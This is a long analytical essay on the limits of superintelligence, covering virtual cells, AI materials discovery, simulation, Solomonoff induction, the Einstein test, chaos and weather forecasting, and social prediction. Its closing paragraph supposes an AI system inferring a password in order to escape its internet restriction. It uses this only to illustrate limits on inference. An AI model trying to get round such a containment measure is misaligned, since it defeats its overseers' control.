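In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the optimism behind Hassabis's conjecture. They argue that a machine with human intelligence would have to emulate the human brain, and that engineers would need a mathematical model that could predict the brain's behaviour to do this. They say the brain is a complex system and that nobody can ever build an adequate model of a whole system of that kind. They conclude that machines with human-level intelligence are as impossible as perpetual motion, and that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow.

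The first step is doubtful, because chess programs beat every human player without emulating a brain, and an aeroplane flies without emulating a bird. Landgrebe and Smith reply that narrow successes like chess depend on fixed rules, and they predicted that machines would never master human conversation. In 2025, however, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked judges to chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was which. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that machine conversation is "doomed to fail".

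Landgrebe and Smith also set too demanding a standard for a model. People cope with the weather, other people and their own bodies without a complete model of any of them. If intelligence required such a model, people would not be intelligent either. Landgrebe and Smith accept that useful models exist for some features of infectious diseases and for the way antibiotics act in the body. These models of complex systems are partial, but they can be enough for a doctor.

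Part of their argument still holds despite these replies. They point out that data from a complex system may not represent the situations the system will meet later, so a model that fits past data can fail without warning. Only experiments can show how often this happens, and biologists have recently tested it on living cells.

### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or the activation of a gene. Several groups have trained large neural networks to do this, using measurements from millions of cells. If the networks worked well enough, biologists could try treatments on a computer first.

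Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) compared seven such models with deliberately simple rules. They used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The simple rule added the two separate effects:

predicted change for A and B together = change for A + change for B

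None of the models predicted the results as accurately as this sum. The sum cannot predict interactions, in which two genes together do something that neither does alone, so the models should have had an advantage there. But they were no better at finding interactions than a rule that predicted no change.

Some researchers, including a group at the company Shift Bioscience, replied that the usual measures of error are misleading because most genes hardly respond to any given change. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 genes change by 2 units and the rest do not change. A rule that always predicts no change has a total squared error of 80. A model that predicts all 20 genes exactly but is wrong by 0.3 on each of the others has a worse error, about 88, even though it correctly predicts the changes a biologist wants to know about. Using measures that give more weight to the genes that respond, the group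 found that some models beat simple rules.

The Arc Institute in California also reported in 2025 that its model State beat simple rules after training on data from more than 100 million treated cells. Its main task was to predict a treatment's effect on one type of cell from its effects on other types, which is easier than predicting the effect of an untried treatment.

These replies weaken the claim that the models have learned nothing, but they do not show that a virtual cell could replace an experiment. Even a perfect virtual cell would leave out the rest of the patient. The researchers who built AlphaFold had a clear target, decades of careful measurements and evolutionarily related proteins to compare. Cell biologists are working with noisier data, and they don't yet agree on how to score a prediction.

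### New crystals, or old ones

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, including about 380,000 that should be stable. GNoME uses a neural network to predict the energy that density functional theory (DFT) would give for a crystal, then checks promising candidates with DFT. At the same time, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Together, the projects seemed to show that automated systems could find new materials and then make them.

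Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share positions at random. The predicted versions had looked new because the calculations gave each element its own fixed positions. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but maintained that the robots had shown they could make compounds on their own.

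Disorder matters because heat favours it. If two elements share a set of positions evenly and at random, the disorder lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, or about 0.06 electronvolts at 1,000 kelvin. If a quarter of the atoms sit in such positions, this comes to about 0.015 electronvolts per atom. GNoME's network had a smaller typical error, 0.011 electronvolts per atom, but that figure measures how closely the network matched DFT calculations on ordered crystals. The calculations left out the disorder, so matching them more closely would not have revealed the problem.

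Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, found little evidence that GNoME's list contained compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of the entries contained scarce radioactive elements. Many of the predictions were sound, though, since other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. The list is a plausible starting point for a search, but most of its entries are not yet discoveries.

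### Leaving out what matters

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks this kind of omission is a general problem. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he responds to the idea that an AI system could train itself in a simulated world, as chess programs do by playing against themselves. Winning a simulated chess game is the same as winning a real one because the rules fully define the game, but launching a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than launching a real one.

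No computer can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to choose what to leave out. To choose well, they need to know how rockets fail. For example, sloshing fuel can push a rocket off course. Engineers who know this can allow for it in the real rocket, but those who don't will probably leave it out of the simulator too. The simulator is therefore least reliable for failures that nobody has thought of.

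Lee's main evidence is the driverless car company Waymo. By 2021 its cars had driven 20 million miles on real roads, and its software had driven another 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times as far as a typical American drives in a lifetime. The cars crashed far less often than human drivers. But when Lee wrote, they still struggled with directions from police officers, whose behaviour is hard to simulate, and they did not carry passengers on freeways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in 2025. By then its cars had driven more than 100 million miles on real roads with nobody at the wheel, which fits Lee's view that a good simulator needs a great deal of real data.

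Varying the details of a simulation can partly make up for its inaccuracy. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, it varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other details from one simulation to the next. The hand learned to cope with a wide range of conditions, and real conditions were close enough to that range for the skill to transfer. A superintelligence could vary far more details than people would think of, and it might notice possible failures that engineers had missed. It would still need some evidence about which variations occur in reality.

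For some tasks, the system lacks particular facts. Lee imagines a Chinese leader who asks an AI system for the best way to invade Taiwan. The result would depend on where Taiwan keeps its troops, whether it has weapons China does not know about, and whether the American public would support going to war. A better simulator could calculate the consequences of each possibility, but it could not determine from the laws of physics which one is true.

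## How much could it work out from very little evidence?

Even an excellent simulator needs facts about the case at hand, and Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need far fewer than people do. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", people receive pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and work out a great deal about its physics from the first few. He also wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

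Yudkowsky claimed that relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", not that the system would believe it, and he allowed that Newton's theory might well rank above it. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, takes the passage to mean that the system would give both theories a fairly high probability. It could also mean only that relativity would be somewhere on the system's list of ideas. That claim is much easier to defend, but a theory on a very long list is of little use until evidence moves it towards the top.

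### The ideal learner

Yudkowsky calls his superintelligence "Bayesian", which means it assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence arrives. The ideal learner of this kind is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and predicts the next bit from the weights of the programs that remain.

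Suppose a program of *n* bits generates everything the learner will ever see, and the learner always guesses the bit with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start, and the true program never loses its 2^(−*n*), so the learner can make at most *n* mistakes, however long the data continue. If the world involves chance, a similar limit applies to the learner's probabilities:

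expected sum of (learner's probability − true probability)² ≤ *K* × (ln 2)/2

Here the sum runs over all predictions, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. For a program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, the total error could not exceed about 2,800, even over infinitely many predictions. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other prediction method learns more from the same data, averaged over all computable worlds.

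AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, uses these predictions to choose actions that earn reward. It will therefore run an experiment if it expects the knowledge to help it earn more reward later, but a system that only watches a webcam cannot run experiments.

No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly. To calculate the weights, it would have to determine which programs eventually output the observed data. Some programs run forever without doing so, and identifying them all would require solving the halting problem. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing time, but the simplest ones need enormous increases in computing time for small gains.

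For the ideal learner, the weak reading of Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true, because programs that contain relativity are on its list before the first frame arrives. But if relativity and a rival theory predict exactly the same frames, the frames cannot change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | rival) = old odds × 1

If the rival's program is 1,000 bits shorter, the odds against relativity stay at about 10³⁰¹ to 1 for as long as both theories predict the same pixels. The limit on mistakes doesn't help, because a learner with the wrong theory of gravity makes no mistakes during that time.

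The odds also depend on the programming language. Changing the language alters the length of any program by at most a fixed amount. That difference hardly matters once there are enough data, but with only three frames it could change which theory ranks higher.

### The falling apple in numbers

For an apple near the Earth's surface, relativity departs from Newton's theory by a fraction of about

*GM*/(*rc*²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

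where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. This is less than one part in a billion. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 2 millimetres. An apple that starts to fall at the first frame will have fallen about 2.2 centimetres, or 11 pixels, by the third. The difference between the two theories over that distance is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, which is less than the width of an atom and more than 100 million times smaller than a pixel.

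Three frames would not establish Newton's theory either. Three positions are only enough to calculate one acceleration, so they can't show whether it is constant. An error of one pixel in the middle position would change the calculated acceleration by more than a third. In Newton's theory, gravity also weakens with height, but only by about three parts in ten million over one metre.

titotal points out that a video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, because the apples do not visibly attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move only about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, but the argument doesn't depend on it.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by the attraction between masses, the learner would have to assume an unseen object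 about 6 × 10²⁵ times as heavy as an apple. A rule that everything accelerates downwards at the same rate is shorter and fits the video just as well. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the 1790s, he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

### How much a picture reveals

Some readers replied to titotal that a few images contain far more information than the theory needs. The basic equations of relativity and quantum physics might fit into less than a kilobyte, while three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 2.8 megabytes. Shadows show where the light comes from, and coloured fringes at the edges of objects show that a lens bends some colours more than others. titotal partly agrees, and thinks two frames of a slightly rotating apple could be enough to infer solid objects in three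 dimensions.

But very few of those megabytes concern gravity. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on produces a huge file that shows almost nothing. A webcam also reduces the light at each pixel to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and nobody can recover the full spectrum from them. titotal's example pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics programs that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so an apple's appearance does not imply either theory.

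Another reply is that relativity may be simpler than it seems. Its central equation is short in the language of curved geometry, and Solomonoff induction does not penalize a theory for being slow to compute. This point about simplicity is fair, but Einstein found curved spacetime natural because he already had the laws of electromagnetism and good evidence that the speed of light is the same for every observer. Three frames of an apple would provide neither.

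A program that uses the laws of physics to output the frames must also describe the camera, the planet, the apple and the light, which takes far more bits than the laws themselves. After three frames, the ideal learner would probably favour a program that just draws a red disc moving down a screen. A long and varied recording could reverse that preference, because the same few laws would then explain many different scenes.

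These objections defeat the example but not Yudkowsky's broader point that a more intelligent system could learn more from the same evidence. Astronomers can detect a distant planet from a slight, regular dimming of its star's light, and they can tell which elements the star contains because earlier experiments on Earth established how atoms emit light. A real superintelligence would presumably have those results too, and titotal agrees that it could derive the laws of physics from past experiments much faster than people did.

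### Having a theory and knowing that it is true

Einstein calculated that Mercury's orbit should turn by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, matching a discrepancy astronomers had known about for decades. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) calls this a very good "postdiction", because Einstein had adjusted nothing to make the number fit. Einstein's theory also made a new prediction, that the sun would bend passing starlight by twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gave. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues tested it by photographing stars during the solar eclipse of 1919. A superintelligence might have reached the prediction years earlier, but it would still have needed the photographs to test it.

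Physicists are in a similar position with quantum gravity, the attempt to combine relativity with quantum mechanics. They have several candidate theories and no experiment that favours one of them. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint proposing another approach, developed with GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), he claims to get finite answers from calculations that normally give infinity. One physicist pointed out problems the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if every calculation is right, physicists will have to test the theory to know whether it describes our universe.

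In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that the hard part of general relativity was thinking of it. Language models learn by reducing their errors, but Newton's theory left almost none to reduce. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers had blamed it on an unseen planet, Vulcan. Zahavy expects that an AI system would also have blamed an unseen planet, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. Einstein started instead by imagining a falling person who doesn't feel their own weight. Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

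Einstein had more evidence than this suggests. By 1915 astronomers had looked for Vulcan during several eclipses without finding it. Experiments had also shown that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in a hundred million, which was a coincidence in Newton's theory. A learner that preferred simple explanations would have had reason to look for a theory that explained it.

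### The Einstein test

Researchers could settle some of this by testing whether an AI system can make a famous discovery without having read about it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposed this as a practical test of superintelligence. In a later version, also titled *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), the system can propose experiments, and experts decide whether each would have been possible at the time of the original discovery. The system is therefore not limited to what a camera happens to record.

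Hassabis has proposed a similar test for human-level AI. As Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes it, developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1905, give it the puzzling experimental results of the time and see whether it invented special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. Hassabis said that current systems "clearly can't". According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that such a feat would show superintelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional. But Einstein was one person, so matching him would not meet the DeepMind standard of beating tens of thousands of experts.

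The test gives the system some help. Hendrik Lorentz had published the main equations of special relativity in 1904, although he interpreted them differently. And whoever selects the puzzling results already knows which ones turned out to matter.

Several groups have now trained models only on old texts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from digitised books. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions. They taught the model to follow instructions using answers that contained only words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". They then measured how well it predicted the text of descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It predicted descriptions of events after 1913 less well, whereas a modern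 model's performance changed little across the centuries.

Later knowledge is hard to keep out of a model meant to learn only from old text. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a larger model, in April 2026. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, but Luo and colleagues report that it could still name the American president of 1936. Michael Hla gave GPT-1900 extra training on old physics texts, with a final stage aimed at discovery. His standard version was trained on some data from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which describes a stricter version.

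Luo and colleagues tested language and general knowledge, not discovery, but their results show how far these models are from being able to take the Einstein test. The table gives the models' scores on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
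| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

The modern wording of the questions puts the old models at a disadvantage. But a model that does no better than guessing on school science would fail to discover relativity even if a larger model could. Developers can't simply train a much larger one, because too little old text survives in digital form. Llama 3.1, the modern model in the surprise test, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as are in TypewriterLM's collection. A failure on the Einstein test is therefore weak evidence about superintelligence, and a success would be hard to trust until the researchers had ruled out leaks, including hints from a training stage that rewarded the known answer.

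The strongest current models can't take the test, because they have read about relativity, but they are very good at physics problems with definite answers. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that when researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong, only 12 contained real physics errors. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers, said it was "not clear yet" whether AI could carry out research from start to finish. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes another experiment, in which ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and within hours drafted a paper that people then spent weeks checking.

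### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suspects that more training on human writing will not be enough. His "abstraction barrier" hypothesis is that systems trained mainly on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. He argues that computation only manipulates symbols, so a being with experiences must first connect those symbols to the physical world. To illustrate the idea, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation or the methods of calculus.

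That is an intuition about an experiment nobody has run, and simpler programs have already found useful quantities in raw data. In 2009, a program at Cornell University worked out physical laws from measurements of a swinging pendulum, according to BBC Science Focus. A later program at Columbia University watched videos and searched for the smallest set of variables that could describe the motion, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. For a double pendulum, which needs four variables, it estimated 4.7. These programs had no experiences, as far as anyone knows, so they count against the strongest version of Lerchner's claim. But people chose simple systems for them to study, and finding the variables of a pendulum is much easier than inventing the idea of curved spacetime.

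Genewein and colleagues add that the barrier might limit each AI system without limiting a large group, and that systems could learn new concepts by interacting with the world. Some AI systems already control laboratory equipment. In an experiment at Yale, Claude varies the shape of laser pulses, fires them at a rubidium atom and collects the results. The News International reports that one night of this can replace a week of human work. However, a laser pulse gives its result far sooner than a drug trial does.

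## How far ahead could it forecast the future?

Even a system that knew every law of nature could fail to predict the future, because small errors in its knowledge of the present may grow until they ruin the forecast. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can calculate where a pinball will be after a few seconds among the bumpers. There are no reliable equations for human affairs, so the best evidence of how predictable they are comes from studies and contests in which people, and now AI systems, have tried to forecast events.

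### How errors grow

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state of a chaotic system with an error of δ. The error grows exponentially, so after a time *t* the forecast is wrong by about

δ × e^(λ*t*)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate at which errors grow. Let *L* be the size of error at which the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. The forecast gets that bad at the time *T* when δ × e^(λ*T*) = *L*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the prediction horizon:

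*T* = (1/λ) ln(*L*/δ)

Because of the logarithm, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by 6.9/λ, however good the measurements already were. A forecaster who measures to one part in a thousand would need one part in a million to forecast twice as far ahead, and one part in a trillion to forecast four times as far. The formula also assumes a perfect model and unlimited computing power, so a real forecast will usually fail sooner.

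### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. The ball bounces without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the predicted point, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the predicted and actual paths spread apart on the way to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least twice the gap between disks divided by the radius, or 2 × 5/2 = 5.

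With time measured in bounces, λ is therefore ln 5, or about 1.6. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is larger than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |
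| 0.1 picometres (a thousandth of an atom) | 16.2 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it and adds only about four bounces.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle alone would allow an 80-gram steel ball to be placed to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which is precise enough to predict a little over 20 bounces, although heat and collisions with air molecules would spoil the forecast before that. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could ever predict more than 12 bounces, but this limit is too low because it assumes the principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The extra precision hardly helps the forecaster, since a measurement ten million times more precise does not even double the number of predictable bounces.

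A conference paper, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), found the same pattern in a simple rule that replaces a number *x* with *x*² − 1.9 every second. A starting error of 10⁻¹⁰ ruined the forecast after 49 seconds, and an error a million times smaller ruined it after 74. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. That goes too far, because much of what people want to predict is not chaotic, and where it is, they are often far from the limit of measurement. Even a small lead can be valuable. The paper notes that a machine that predicts share prices five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading.

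### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known prediction horizon is for weather. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested a limit of about two weeks. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think no improvement in measurement could remove such a limit.

Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors in them grow faster and then spread to larger swirls. In the standard theory of turbulence, a swirl half as wide lasts about 63% as long. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest swirl they can measure, they therefore gain only 63% as much extra time as they did from the previous halving. If the first halving gained one day, the total gain would be

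1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7 days

even after infinitely many halvings. In pinball, by contrast, each halving of the error adds the same amount of time, at least until quantum mechanics intervenes. Meteorologists call this faster growth of smaller errors the real butterfly effect.

Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out processes that matter in the atmosphere. More realistic models have given slightly longer limits. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that a tenfold reduction in current errors in forecasts' starting conditions would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to show individual storm systems, errors stopped growing after about 17 days at those latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

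Weather forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade, while the computing power behind them has grown exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023) guess in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that the gains have been steady because each extra day is exponentially harder to predict. If so, Amodei is right to expect that even a very powerful AI could forecast only a little further ahead.

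### A month of weather, in hindsight

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. They ran a forecast from the recorded weather on a given day in 2020, compared it with what happened next, adjusted the starting weather to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Across 732 starting times, the adjustments reduced the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still showed some skill at 33 days.

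Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the following weeks' weather to choose the starting point. They present the result as proof that such starting points exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in advance. Finding them would be difficult, because beyond 14 days the adjustments had to be so fine that Vonich and Hakim switched from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers.

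The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes rather than errors in the recorded weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting points to a different AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, that model's four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting weather alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters for each forecast. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting weather. If either change can make the model match a known outcome, the match doesn't show whether the starting weather or the model was wrong. They write that the new results raise "uncertainty about our earlier interpretation", because their method may have fitted details peculiar to each case.

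AI weather models may also be poor evidence about the limit of weather prediction because they do not reproduce the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they do poorly at capturing the rapid early growth of very small errors. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for a simulated year each and found that the stable ones filtered out noise the researchers had added. A model that smooths away small disturbances could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

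*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces AI weather models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors, to their training data. These data record the weather on a coarse grid at intervals of an hour or more, so they leave out small, fast motions. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time. When each version was run by itself, small errors grew rapidly in the 1-hour version, much as the butterfly effect requires, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without the errors that small motions bring.

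Another explanation, which Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper, is that small errors in the real atmosphere may hardly affect large weather patterns. If they are right, the true limit of weather forecasting could be a month or more. A skilful 30-day forecast made in advance would be much better evidence for this than any result obtained in hindsight.

Confident pessimism about weather forecasting has been wrong before. AI models can now forecast the weather from about 40 years of past records alone, and they outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures. One estimate had held that this would take about 10³⁰ years of data. It assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day when the weather all over the world closely matched today's, whereas neural networks learn general patterns that apply in many places. As Rutherford did with atomic power, the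 sceptics took a good argument against one method and applied it to every method.

### Why averages can stay predictable

A forecaster who can't predict the weather in Paris on 7 July 2040 can still be almost certain that July will be warmer there than January, because the difference depends on the tilt of the Earth, not on the details of today's weather. Similarly, if the rule *x*² − 1.9 is applied repeatedly from an imperfectly known start near 0.5, nobody can predict the value for long, but it always stays between −1.9 and 1.71. A simulation can also estimate how often the value falls in each part of that range without following the real path.

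Averages are easier to predict partly because independent accidents tend to cancel out. If each of a million insured houses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the insurer can expect 1,000 fires, give or take about 60, without knowing which houses will burn. But if a single wildfire can destroy a whole town, the fires are no longer independent and the total becomes much less certain.

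Heninger and Johnson describe two other ways averages can become unpredictable. Some chaotic systems settle into different long-run patterns depending on how they start. In others, the averages drift chaotically. A superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

### Predicting families and popularity

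Nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for a person's life, but researchers can give many forecasters the same data and see how well the best perform. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

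The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every family. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

The 160 teams used many different methods but gained little over the simple model, which suggests that a superintelligence with the same data would not have done much better. This doesn't show that the children's lives were inherently unpredictable. The data had about three times as many variables as families, which makes subtle patterns hard to learn. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that some of the error came from limited data and some from causes the surveys had not measured or could not have measured, such as events after the child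 turned nine.

Popularity is also hard to predict. Travis Martin and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using detailed information about the posts, the people who sent them and their past success. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network. A forecaster who knew everything about it could in theory predict much better, but even slight uncertainty about how appealing each post was made its spread much less predictable.

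In a 2006 experiment, Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. They divided many of the listeners into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. The same songs became hits in some groups and not in others, although the best rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. Knowing everything about the songs would not have been enough to predict the hits, because success also depended on what the first few listeners happened to choose.

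A system that can update its forecast as events unfold can do much better than one that has to predict everything at the start. Justin Cheng and colleagues found in 2014 that, given data on the first five reshares of a Facebook photo, a program could predict whether the number of reshares would double with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What Tetlock found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. In a 2005 book he reported that the average expert did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead.

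Tetlock's later work showed that some people can predict world events well. In a tournament that the US intelligence agencies began funding in 2011, he and Barbara Mellers identified a small group of "superforecasters" who beat other participants year after year. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

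If chaos had been the main obstacle, then to see five times as far, a forecaster would have had to become precise enough to raise *L*/δ from, say, 10 to 100,000. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, so the regular forecasters were more likely making avoidable mistakes. It is unknown how many such mistakes the superforecasters still make.

How far ahead one can forecast also depends on the subject. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues revisited predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. Specialists had been better than non-specialists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

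### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can react to a forecast and change the outcome. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers who will use a bridge tomorrow, and more drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is higher. If the service announces a share *f*, the actual share is 0.9 − 0.6*f*. Announcing 90% would reduce the actual share to 36%. But a forecast of 56.25% would come true, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625.

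In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can be accurate even when it affects the outcome, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the announcement. The forecaster still has to know how people will react. If reactions can jump, there may be no accurate announcement. For example, if every driver avoids a bridge when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50% and uses it otherwise, any announcement will be wrong.

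Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. If depositors trust a forecaster who predicts that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the forecaster predicts that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and it survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster is choosing what will happen. A very accurate and widely trusted AI system would often be in this position, whether or not its developers intended it.

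### What nobody knows yet, and what the evidence leaves out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the course of history. He reasoned that new knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can know today what they will only discover tomorrow, because knowing it would mean they had already discovered it. He concluded that neither a scientist nor a calculating machine can predict its own future results.

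Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but much else can still be predicted, and he accepted that it did not rule out every kind of social prediction. Engineers expected chips to become denser long before they knew how they would manage it. A superintelligence might also predict what people will discover by discovering it first. But it couldn't know the content of its own later discoveries in advance. If those discoveries came to shape history more than human ones did, Popper's argument would apply to its forecasts too.

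titotal illustrates a more ordinary limit with a password. An employee of an AI company chats with an AI system for a week and has set a password of up to ten characters that keeps it off the internet. Could the system work out the password from the chat and get it right on the first guess? With ten lower-case letters and digits, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possibilities. The system can improve its odds by favouring English words and common patterns, and by revising the probabilities as it learns about the employee. But to learn much from an angry reply, it would have to know whether the employee is an irritable person or has just had an argument with the boss.

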